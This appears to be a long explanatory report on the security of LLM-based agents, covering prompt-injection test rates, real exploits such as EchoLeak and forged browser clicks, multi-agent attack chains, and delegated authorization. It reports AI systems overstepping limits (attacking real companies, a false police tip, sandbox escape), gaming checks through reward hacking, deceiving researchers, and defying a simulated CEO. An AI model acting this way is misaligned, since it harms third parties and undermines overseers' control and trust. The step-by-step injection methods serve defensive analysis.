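
Claude Opus 5 did better than both Fable models against the first attacker and worse than both against the second. A better attacker can change how models rank as well as how often attacks succeed, so a firm cannot safely choose between two models based on one test. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test because it trains on the same scenarios used to evaluate the models. Few criminals could practise that thoroughly on a copy of their target.

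The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 also mix two models. When a request looks like it might help with hacking, Anthropic's filter passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as it did with about 64% of requests in the second test. The successful attacks all came through the older model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for the newer model, but the filter does not sort requests at random and may have left it with attacks that were easier to resist. For the user, it makes little difference which model the attack succeeded against.

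In other settings, Claude Fable 5.1 resisted attacks much better. When it operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. When it used a web browser, attacks that people had developed against an earlier Claude model succeeded in 2.6% of attempts, and in none when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on.

Most models in the March competition could not reason before they acted. According to the same system card, 3.6% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded on the computer-use test without reasoning, and 0.2% succeeded with it. Against the stronger coding attacker, though, the model did slightly worse with reasoning. Switching reasoning off probably raised the competition's rates for some models, but no single factor would correct them all.

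Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models. Anthropic then released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

OpenAI's system card describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own scores for the related model GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% for attacks that arrive directly and 97.13% for those that arrive through outside content. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and it means that about one attack in 35 succeeded. GPT-5.6 had shown the same weakness to attacks through outside content,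 according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Google's Gemini 4 models appear hard to attack successfully. The security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. *FrontierBreach* describes the company's benchmark as the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that the model is not immune.

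These rates come from different attacks and different definitions of success, so comparing OpenAI's 2.9% with Anthropic's 0.1% would not show which company's model is safer. A shared competition allows fairer comparisons. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

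### Demonstrations and victims

All the rates so far come from organised tests, but researchers have also broken into products that people were using. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later read it while answering an unrelated question and send private data out. Cross notes that the victim did not have to click anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in 2025, and Microsoft repaired it and reported that no customers were affected.

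*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reviews attacks on agents that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One team, the security firm Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. The extension started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

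Unlike in the competitions, the attacker does not need to manipulate the model, because the software around it accepts a forged command as the user's own. The forged click works every time, so training the model to resist injected text would not lower the attack's success rate. However, the victim first has to install a malicious extension. Manifold's work was again a demonstration. A firm that chose its agent by the model's injection scores could easily overlook this kind of flaw.

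Criminals have used agents against their owners at least once. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. On the computers of people who installed them, the malicious code looked for AI coding agents and told them to search for files worth stealing. It then posted stolen passwords and keys on the victims' own public pages. The case shows that criminals see the value of an agent with access to files, but not that they can take one over with an email, because the attackers were already running code on the machines when they instructed the agents.

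Known cases of harm from prompt injection itself are still few. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security organisation OWASP again ranked it as the most serious risk for applications built on language models. Cross quotes an IBM estimate that an average breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million. If that is right, some organisations have paid heavily, but we can't tell from an average how many breaches there were.

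### From a laboratory rate to a real frequency

An attack success rate measures how often a given kind of attack on an agent works when someone tries it. To estimate how often attackers will hijack its mail agent, the accounting firm would also need to know how many of its emails contain attacks.

Suppose the firm receives 100 emails a day, or 25,000 in a working year, and 0.5% of attacks on its agent succeed. If one email in 1,000 contains an attack, the firm can expect 25 attacks a year and about one success every eight years. If one in 100 does, it can expect more than one success a year. The laboratory success rate is the same in both cases, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of emails that contain such attacks.

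The 0.5% might not apply to this firm either. Its attackers would not know the agent's tools or the manager's exact request, and the provider's filters would be running, which should lower the rate. But the attackers could study the same product for months and write several emails that build on one another. The possible profit may also be much larger than a share of $40,000. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, but Claude Opus 5's rates against the two Shade attackers, 2.7% and 90.9%, suggest that the attacker's skill alone can matter more than almost anything else.

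Counting real incidents has the opposite weakness, because it misses attacks that nobody notices. The competition rewarded attacks that users would not notice, and participants produced 8,648 successes. If a real attack is equally well hidden, the manager sees nothing wrong in the inbox and reports nothing. The small number of known victims might mean that criminals still find ordinary fraud easier, or that some victims don't know they were attacked. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, which could show whether a particular user was attacked. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are so long and complicated that people can hardly check them.

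## Can an agent exceed its instructions when nobody attacks it?

An agent's tool calls might also include harmful actions that no attacker caused. The third of the six assumptions was that, apart from bugs, an agent does what its owner programmed it to do. But the owner of an LLM-based agent mostly gives it instructions instead of a program, and the agent can exceed those instructions for at least three reasons.

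An agent may *misunderstand the request*. If the manager at the accounting firm tells the mail agent to "deal with" overdue invoices, meaning that it should file them, the agent might write to clients and demand payment. It may also *pursue the task past a restriction*. If the manager asks it to send a client a large report and the mail system rejects the attachment, the agent might upload the report to a public website and send the client a link instead of reporting the problem. Finally, it may have *aims that differ from its principal's*. For example, it might hide emails about the firm's plan to replace it. A model's "aims" here means the outcomes that its actions tend to favour, whether or not it wants anything.

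Clearer instructions can prevent a misunderstanding. They help less with an agent that works around restrictions, and least with one that has aims other than those it was given, since that agent may also conceal what it does.

### What Claude did on real websites

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. It describes four kinds of unintended action that the company's Claude models took on other organisations' websites and servers. The table gives an example of each, mostly from Park's Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026).

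| Obstacle | What Claude did instead of stopping | Models involved in such cases |
|---|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Exploited a flaw to run its calculation on the university's server | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 |
| A practice form did not open | Filled in the real form | a research model, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| A local government's map data required an access token | Found a token and requested the data directly | Claude Mythos 5 |
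| Claude's tool for fetching web pages limited the length of addresses | Shortened the address with a free online service | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and others |

Nobody had asked for an attack in any of these cases. Claude was searching the web, analysing scientific data or filling in forms. Most of this happened in tests that deliberately allowed internet access, because realistic search tasks are hard to simulate. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

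According to Anthropic, most of the cases show what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Since this is a share of the cases Anthropic found, we cannot infer from it how often Claude does this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents found or transcripts reviewed. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour will turn up.

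*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its replies. If the accounting firm's agent wrote 25,000 replies a year at just under that rate, it would get around a restriction roughly two or three times a year. The monitoring may have missed some cases, and later models may behave differently.

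### The false police tip

In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

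Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. However, they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude did not get around any obstacle, so the tip looks more like the result of a misunderstood request than of persistence. Most people would consider a false murder tip destructive even without a separate rule about forms, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

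Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude had sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". Both organisations had a record of the tip all along, but nobody had looked at it. If the form had delivered the tip normally, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

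Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo, but they may still miss new ones.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

Anthropic had already reported four more serious incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test environment was online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

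In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, downloaded user data and deleted records. In its written reasoning, Claude correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Misunderstanding therefore explains a good part of Claude's behaviour, although Claude had barely checked whether its assumption was right.

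Claude Mythos 5 went further. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic's September assessment withdrew that judgement after a series of experiments:

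1. Researchers restarted the model partway through the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully.
2. They gave it unambiguous evidence. Only then did it stop.
3. They showed fresh copies of the model single tool results from the incident, without the history. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system.

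The company concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 thus pursued its task past a restriction, and its stated beliefs were a poor guide to its actions.

A later case shows that an agent can exceed its instructions even without the false claim about the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

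### Does any agent have other aims?

Evidence that an agent's aims can differ from its user's comes mainly from staged scenarios. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists cases in which a model acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. In a scenario that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes, Claude reported that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop raising the alarm, but it continued and helped an employee blow the whistle. Some readers may approve of what Claude did, but a company cannot count on an agent to overrule it only when outsiders would agree. The Bureau also notes that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, so it remains unclear what they prove about ordinary work.

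In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this kind of concern. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. That would have made deception a bigger problem, since people who supervise an agent less closely depend more on its own account of what it did.

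Deception alone does not show that a model has aims other than its task. An agent may hide a shortcut just to make the task look complete. Training can also make it harder to tell whether a model has other aims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the program that scored it. It was still trying to succeed at its tasks, but it had learned to treat a high score as success, which is not what its principal would want. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its normal training contributed to the summer's incidents.

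### When a model suspects a test

Newer models do much better in tests of this behaviour. A *sandbox* is an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

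But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never leaves the sandbox in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean it leaves the sandbox in 31% of the scenarios it takes to be real. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% in both groups. The published figure fits both cases, so a firm deploying the agent can't use it to determine the rate in real work, which is the one it needs.

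Looking only at scenarios in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test helps a little to separate the two groups, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. When researchers weakened the internal suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more often, though still fairly rarely.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time, and they acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might hold back on a real system, or they might mistake one for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

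The fall from 39% to about 3% is still probably a real improvement. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing suspicion less often, so suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The figures are good evidence that newer models overstep less, but weaker evidence of how often they will overstep in real use.

### Repairing a bug and repairing a model

Rule-based agents also do things their owners never wanted, but a programmer can correct their rules directly. If a rule-based program for testing web forms had sent the police a false tip, its programmer could add a condition that lets it submit forms only on listed test sites.

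Claude has no such rules to correct. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single cause. It can change the training and test again, but this only makes the behaviour less likely. Anthropic came closest to undoing a faulty edit in February 2026, when it noticed Mythos Preview learning to game its training. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. This worked because staff spotted the problem soon after it appeared.

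The programmer's condition would also work in Claude's harness, but an agent meant to use unfamiliar websites can't do its job if it's limited to a short list of approved ones.

### Employees and configuration errors

Some people would treat an agent like an employee who might be careless or dishonest. Companies cannot know their employees' intentions either, so they limit what each person can access, require a second signature for large payments and keep records. These measures protect against both carelessness and dishonesty, so companies do not need to know which to expect.

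Others attribute such incidents to ordinary failures of configuration and permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that the cause of the four cybersecurity incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since asked its testing partners to isolate cybersecurity tests by default, check that every exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

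Configuration explains why the harm was possible, but not why the agent caused it. A rule-based program with the same open connection would have used it only in ways its code provided for. In the October cases the connection was intentional, and an agent needs one to search the web. Examining the configuration therefore helps in deciding what limits to set, but it does not justify assuming that an agent stays within its instructions.

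The comparison with employees fits these cases better, though it can also mislead. An employer can usually count on an employee's common sense about murder tips and fear of dismissal or prosecution. Good references from past jobs are also stronger evidence than good test results from a model that may have recognised the tests. Thousands of firms may run the same model and get the same bad decision on the same day, whereas a careless bookkeeper works for only one firm.

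## Can one agent trust what another tells it?

Many systems now divide a job among several LLM-based agents. Often one of them, the *orchestrator*, assigns tasks and uses the replies to decide what happens next. These agents depend on one another's messages, and the fourth of the six assumptions was that messages have agreed meanings.

The accounting firm could split its mail agent in two. A reading agent could only read the mail. A records agent could open client files and send email, but would never see a stranger's message. Jansen and Karygiannis recommended a similar split when they kept the signing key away from the agent that browsed shops without buying. The split protects the firm only if the reading agent's messages cannot carry a stranger's instructions to the records agent.

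In a system built to the FIPA standard, the reading agent would send an "inform" message giving 14 May as the due date of invoice 318. A programmer has written the code that handles each kind of message, and the code for "inform" might store a date but never send a tax return. The sender could still lie about the date, and Shoham's agents would have believed the lie.

LLM-based agents often write to each other in ordinary prose. For example, an agent that has read an email might send another agent a message that gives a due date, mentions that the supplier needs the client's tax return to check its account, and quotes part of the email. Nothing in the message reliably separates information from requests, or the first agent's words from those of the email's sender. The receiving model has to infer these distinctions from the wording.

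A fixed format would restore part of the old guarantee. If a message may contain only an invoice number, an amount and a date, the harness can reject anything else. A stranger could then falsify the amount but not add a request. However, the reading agent couldn't report that a client wants to pay in two instalments unless somebody had added a field for it. A free-text field would allow such reports, but it would also let a stranger add requests again.

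### How a stranger's request reaches a second agent

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked such systems with instructions disguised as error messages. Their simplest attack goes like this:

1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator gives the task to a file-reading agent.
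3. The file begins with a false error message, which states that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The rest of the file is a malicious program.
4. The reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator as the result of its task.
5. The orchestrator looks for a way around the error and asks a third agent to run the file.
6. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

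The reading agent is a confused deputy because an attacker with no right to direct the orchestrator can still influence it through that agent's report. The attacker also doesn't need access to the agents' communication channels, because the deceived agent passes the request on in its normal replies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread this way to more than a million agents.

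Triedman and colleagues tested whether a malicious web page could make multi-agent systems run harmful code. They used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, and ran each variant of the attack ten times. The attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. These are the paper's averages across models, but a simple average of its figures for each model gives a higher range, 49 to 77%. Individual results ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in one version of AutoGen.

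Sometimes an agent objected and the attack succeeded anyway. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning not to execute it, and another agent executed it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported only success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code.

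Triedman and colleagues also tried three older prompt injection templates, which almost never worked, and concluded that they had found a new kind of weakness. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had written the new attacks for these systems. CAISI's tests showed that newly written attacks can do far better than old ones even against a single agent. To find out how much the extra agents contribute to the new attacks' success, researchers would have to show the same false error message to one agent that has all the tools.

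### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with a pair in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tried to make each one install a program that gives an attacker remote control. When the request came directly in a user's prompt, 17 models complied. When the request was in white text on a white background in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 did. In the third test, one agent read the document and could ask a second agent, which had command-line access, to run the command. The attack worked with all 18 models.

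The researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable after a single success. That is a low bar for calling a model vulnerable, but one version worked on every model in the two-agent test.

They conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The figure of 100% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because fifteen models had already complied when they read the document alone. Adding a second agent changed the result for only three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4). The two tests also differed in other ways. The second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, and it received a bare command, whereas the hidden text had also contained urgent demands in capital letters or orders to ignore what the model knew. The three models may have refused at first because the hidden text looked like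 an attack.

At the accounting firm, if the reading agent turns a suspicious email into a plain request, the records agent never receives the clues that might have made it refuse.

A second agent can also make a system safer. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. Single agents ran a malicious command that the attacker had added after the computer's address. In the two-agent version, the second agent used only the address, so the attack failed on all three models. The attack succeeded on all three when the tool was instead a file-search program that can also run other commands.

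Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and nobody appears to have repeated either set of attacks on the models of late 2026. The old rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, especially since resistance to prompt injection has improved so much. The closest recent test is in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model Qwen3.8 in a system without an orchestrator. Each agent in that system does what it can of a task and passes the rest to another agent. A single malicious agent could make up to 100% of tasks fail.

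A malicious agent can give the user a wrong answer itself, so this figure does not measure how gullible the other agents were. But some of the attacks depended on the other agents believing what they read. For example, the malicious agent could rewrite the user's task, so that every later agent solved the wrong problem, or claim that it was the coordinator and that all work had to go through it.

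### When agents copy a colleague's cheating

Agents can also lead each other astray when nobody is attacking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how *reward hacking*, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads in groups of agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis of each fixed in advance. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played.

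Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade code written just to pass particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

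| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In FIPA's terms, a line in a record would be an "inform" rather than a request. This one was true, since the system had accepted the cheat, but it still affected whether agents kept to a rule in their own instructions. So even if agents never lied and agreed on what every message meant, one agent's message could lead another to break its rules.

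Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission to cheat. As evidence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents may also learn from a cheat how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Both probably contribute.

Teammates' messages also affected cheating, but only when they warned against it. When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. When an honest agent warned against the cheat, 18 did. The warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

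Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because beyond planting one cheater in each network, Vaid did not choose which agents had a cheating neighbour. The spread also depended heavily on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

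The choice of model matters at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results do not show that one company's models are generally safer.

In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, but agents can also start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

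A similar pattern appeared in a real attack. During tests with monitoring switched off, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left each other messages in file names and used methods that other agents had shared. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that OpenAI partly blames training in which agents learn to work under an orchestrator, because it taught them to defer to other agents. Anderson adds that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages influenced them.

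### What it helps to know about the sender

Poslad and Calisti asked that agents at least prove their identities to each other. Current protocols make this possible. The *Agent2Agent protocol* (A2A) lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, its address and how other agents must identify themselves.

Under A2A, an agent puts its credentials in the header of each web request, outside the message, and the receiving server must check them every time (Red Hat, 2025). Text in a message therefore cannot change which sender the server recognises. The protocol does not specify how agents obtain their credentials.

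A card can also carry a digital signature. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the signature lets another agent confirm that the card came from the internet domain it claims. Without this check, an attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" and warns that a card's descriptions, like tool descriptions, can contain injected instructions. A signature does not prevent this, because attackers can sign their own cards.

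The Model Context Protocol leaves most decisions about trust to the user. Its November 2025 version requires the application that runs the agent to get the user's explicit consent before any tool is called. The protocol also lets a tool's server request text from the user's model. The user must approve these requests, and should be able to control the exact prompt and how much of the result the server receives.

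In practice, consent may be less explicit. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that an application might automatically approve a tool if a trusted server labels it as read-only. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency wrote in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the specification "falls short" on key security points. A revision dated 28 July 2026 removes some weak authentication methods and stops servers from sending unrequested prompts, according to the security company Akamai.

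Suppose the reading agent asks the records agent, in an authenticated message, to send a client's tax return to a supplier. Authentication proves that the reading agent sent the message, and a valid signature would also show that nobody altered it on the way. This keeps out impostors and helps investigators later. But it does not reveal that the request began in a stranger's email, or show that the supplier needs the document or that the manager would agree to send it. In Triedman's attack, every message between the agents would have passed the same authentication check.

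### Which defences work on a whole system?

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems with several LLM-based agents and sorts the defences by what each controls. The table gives one example of each kind and the gap that Yang and colleagues see in it.

| What the defence controls | Example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part and what they may do | Agentic JWT ties each permission to the user's intent | Permissions and data that agents have already passed on |
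| Who can influence whom | DynaTrust adjusts trust in an agent according to its past behaviour | False information that the group has already accepted |
| Suspicious messages and agents | SAIGuard predicts a message's effect and can block it before delivery | Anything the monitor cannot see |
| Where information may go | Maris puts reference monitors between agents and on their tool calls | Hidden channels and reworded secrets |

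Researchers have tested many such defences, but rarely in conditions like those of an open network. Of the 197 works, 44 mainly evaluate security, and only 16 of these test a defence as well as an attack. In 42 of the 44, the same agents take part from start to finish. In the other two, an agent can create a few new agents, but only under the same administrator. A company can therefore learn little from these tests about what happens when unknown agents from other organisations join or leave.

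Many of the tests also cannot show whether having several agents caused the harm. In 21 of the works, a single agent could have suffered the same kind of attack, but only six compared the system with one agent working alone. The 2025 studies have related weaknesses.

A defence may also protect one connection and leave another open. If the firm screens every message from the reading agent to the records agent, a stranger's instruction could still reach the records agent through a client file that both agents can edit. Blocking the reading agent afterwards would not remove what it had already written in the file. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery from an attack less directly than prevention.

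Laws and colleagues tested one defence on a complete system of current models. Their protocol makes the agents produce a cryptographic record of every action, which nobody can alter unnoticed. An auditor then checks the signatures and uses a language model to look for malicious behaviour that broke no formal rule. The auditor detected 98% of the attacks and identified the agent responsible, although the researchers assumed that malicious agents do not work together. Because the auditor examines the record after the task, at the accounting firm it could show which agent had asked for the tax return, but the records agent would already have sent it.

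## Whose authority does an agent act on?

The fifth of the six assumptions is that an agent's name can be traced to someone who can answer for its actions. A signed record of which agent requested a tax return is useful only if this is true. The sixth assumption is that an action is proper if the agent has permission for it. Both assumptions depend on how the agent got its permissions, and many agents use a person's permissions.

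### Borrowed logins and delegated rights

The quickest way for the accounting firm's manager to let an agent into the client files is to give it her password. The file server then cannot distinguish the agent from her, and until she changes the password, the agent can do everything she can, including approving payments and reading staff salaries.

Alternatively, the firm can give the agent its own identity and let the manager *delegate* to it, which means giving it some of her authority for a particular purpose. The agent then logs in as itself and shows that it is working for her.

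If a client's tax return goes to a stranger at 14:02, an investigator will find different things in the log.

| | The agent uses the manager's login | The agent has its own identity and delegated rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The manager | The records agent, for the manager |
| With what authority | Everything the manager may do | Reading and sending one client's files, from 14:00 to 14:15 |
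| How to stop it | Change the manager's password | Cancel the agent's access |

With the first kind of log, the manager cannot prove that she did not send the file herself. A dishonest manager could also send it and blame the agent. The second kind shows which of them sent the file, but not that the idea to send it came from a stranger's email.

### One delegated request, step by step

Suppose the manager asks her agent to find a bakery's unpaid invoices and put the due dates in her calendar. The agent passes the search to a sub-agent.

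1. When the agent starts, the firm's systems check which program it is and give it a short-lived certificate in its own name.
2. The manager logs in to an *authorisation server*, which issues permissions. She allows the agent to read the bakery's files and add calendar entries for fifteen minutes. The agent never receives her password.
3. The server gives the agent an *access token*, a signed piece of data that lists these rights, their expiry time, the manager and the agent. The token works only with a secret key that the agent holds.
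4. The agent asks the authorisation server for a second token for the sub-agent. This one allows only reading the bakery's invoices, for five minutes, and names all three parties.
5. The sub-agent presents its token to the file server, with a fresh signature made with its own key. The server checks the token, the signature and the expiry time, and returns the invoices.
6. If text in an invoice tells the sub-agent to open another client's files, the server refuses, because the token does not cover them.
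7. The agent presents its own token to the calendar service in the same way and adds the due dates.

No single standard covers all of this. *OAuth 2.0* provides the tokens, which let a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol already relies on OAuth 2.0. *SPIFFE* (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) provides the identity in step 1 but does not determine what the program may do.

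Ordinary access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. The signature in step 5 is a *proof of possession*, which the DPoP standard adds to OAuth. If a token requires this proof, a thief who copies it from a log file cannot use it without the key. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token for a local government's map data and could use it immediately, which it probably could not have done if the token had required a key.

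*Transaction tokens*, which are still in development, carry signed details of the original request through the calls that follow it. If the file server calls an archive, and the archive calls another service, the last service can still check who asked for what.

OAuth also has an extension for exchanging tokens, as in step 4. It can record the whole chain from the manager to the sub-agent, but as Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out, it does not calculate how much authority to remove at each step. Muruaga proposes a rule for this. A scope *S* consists of the permitted resources *R*, the permitted actions *A*, the permitted classes of data *D* and the prohibited combinations of actions *X*. The sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope of its own role:

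*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

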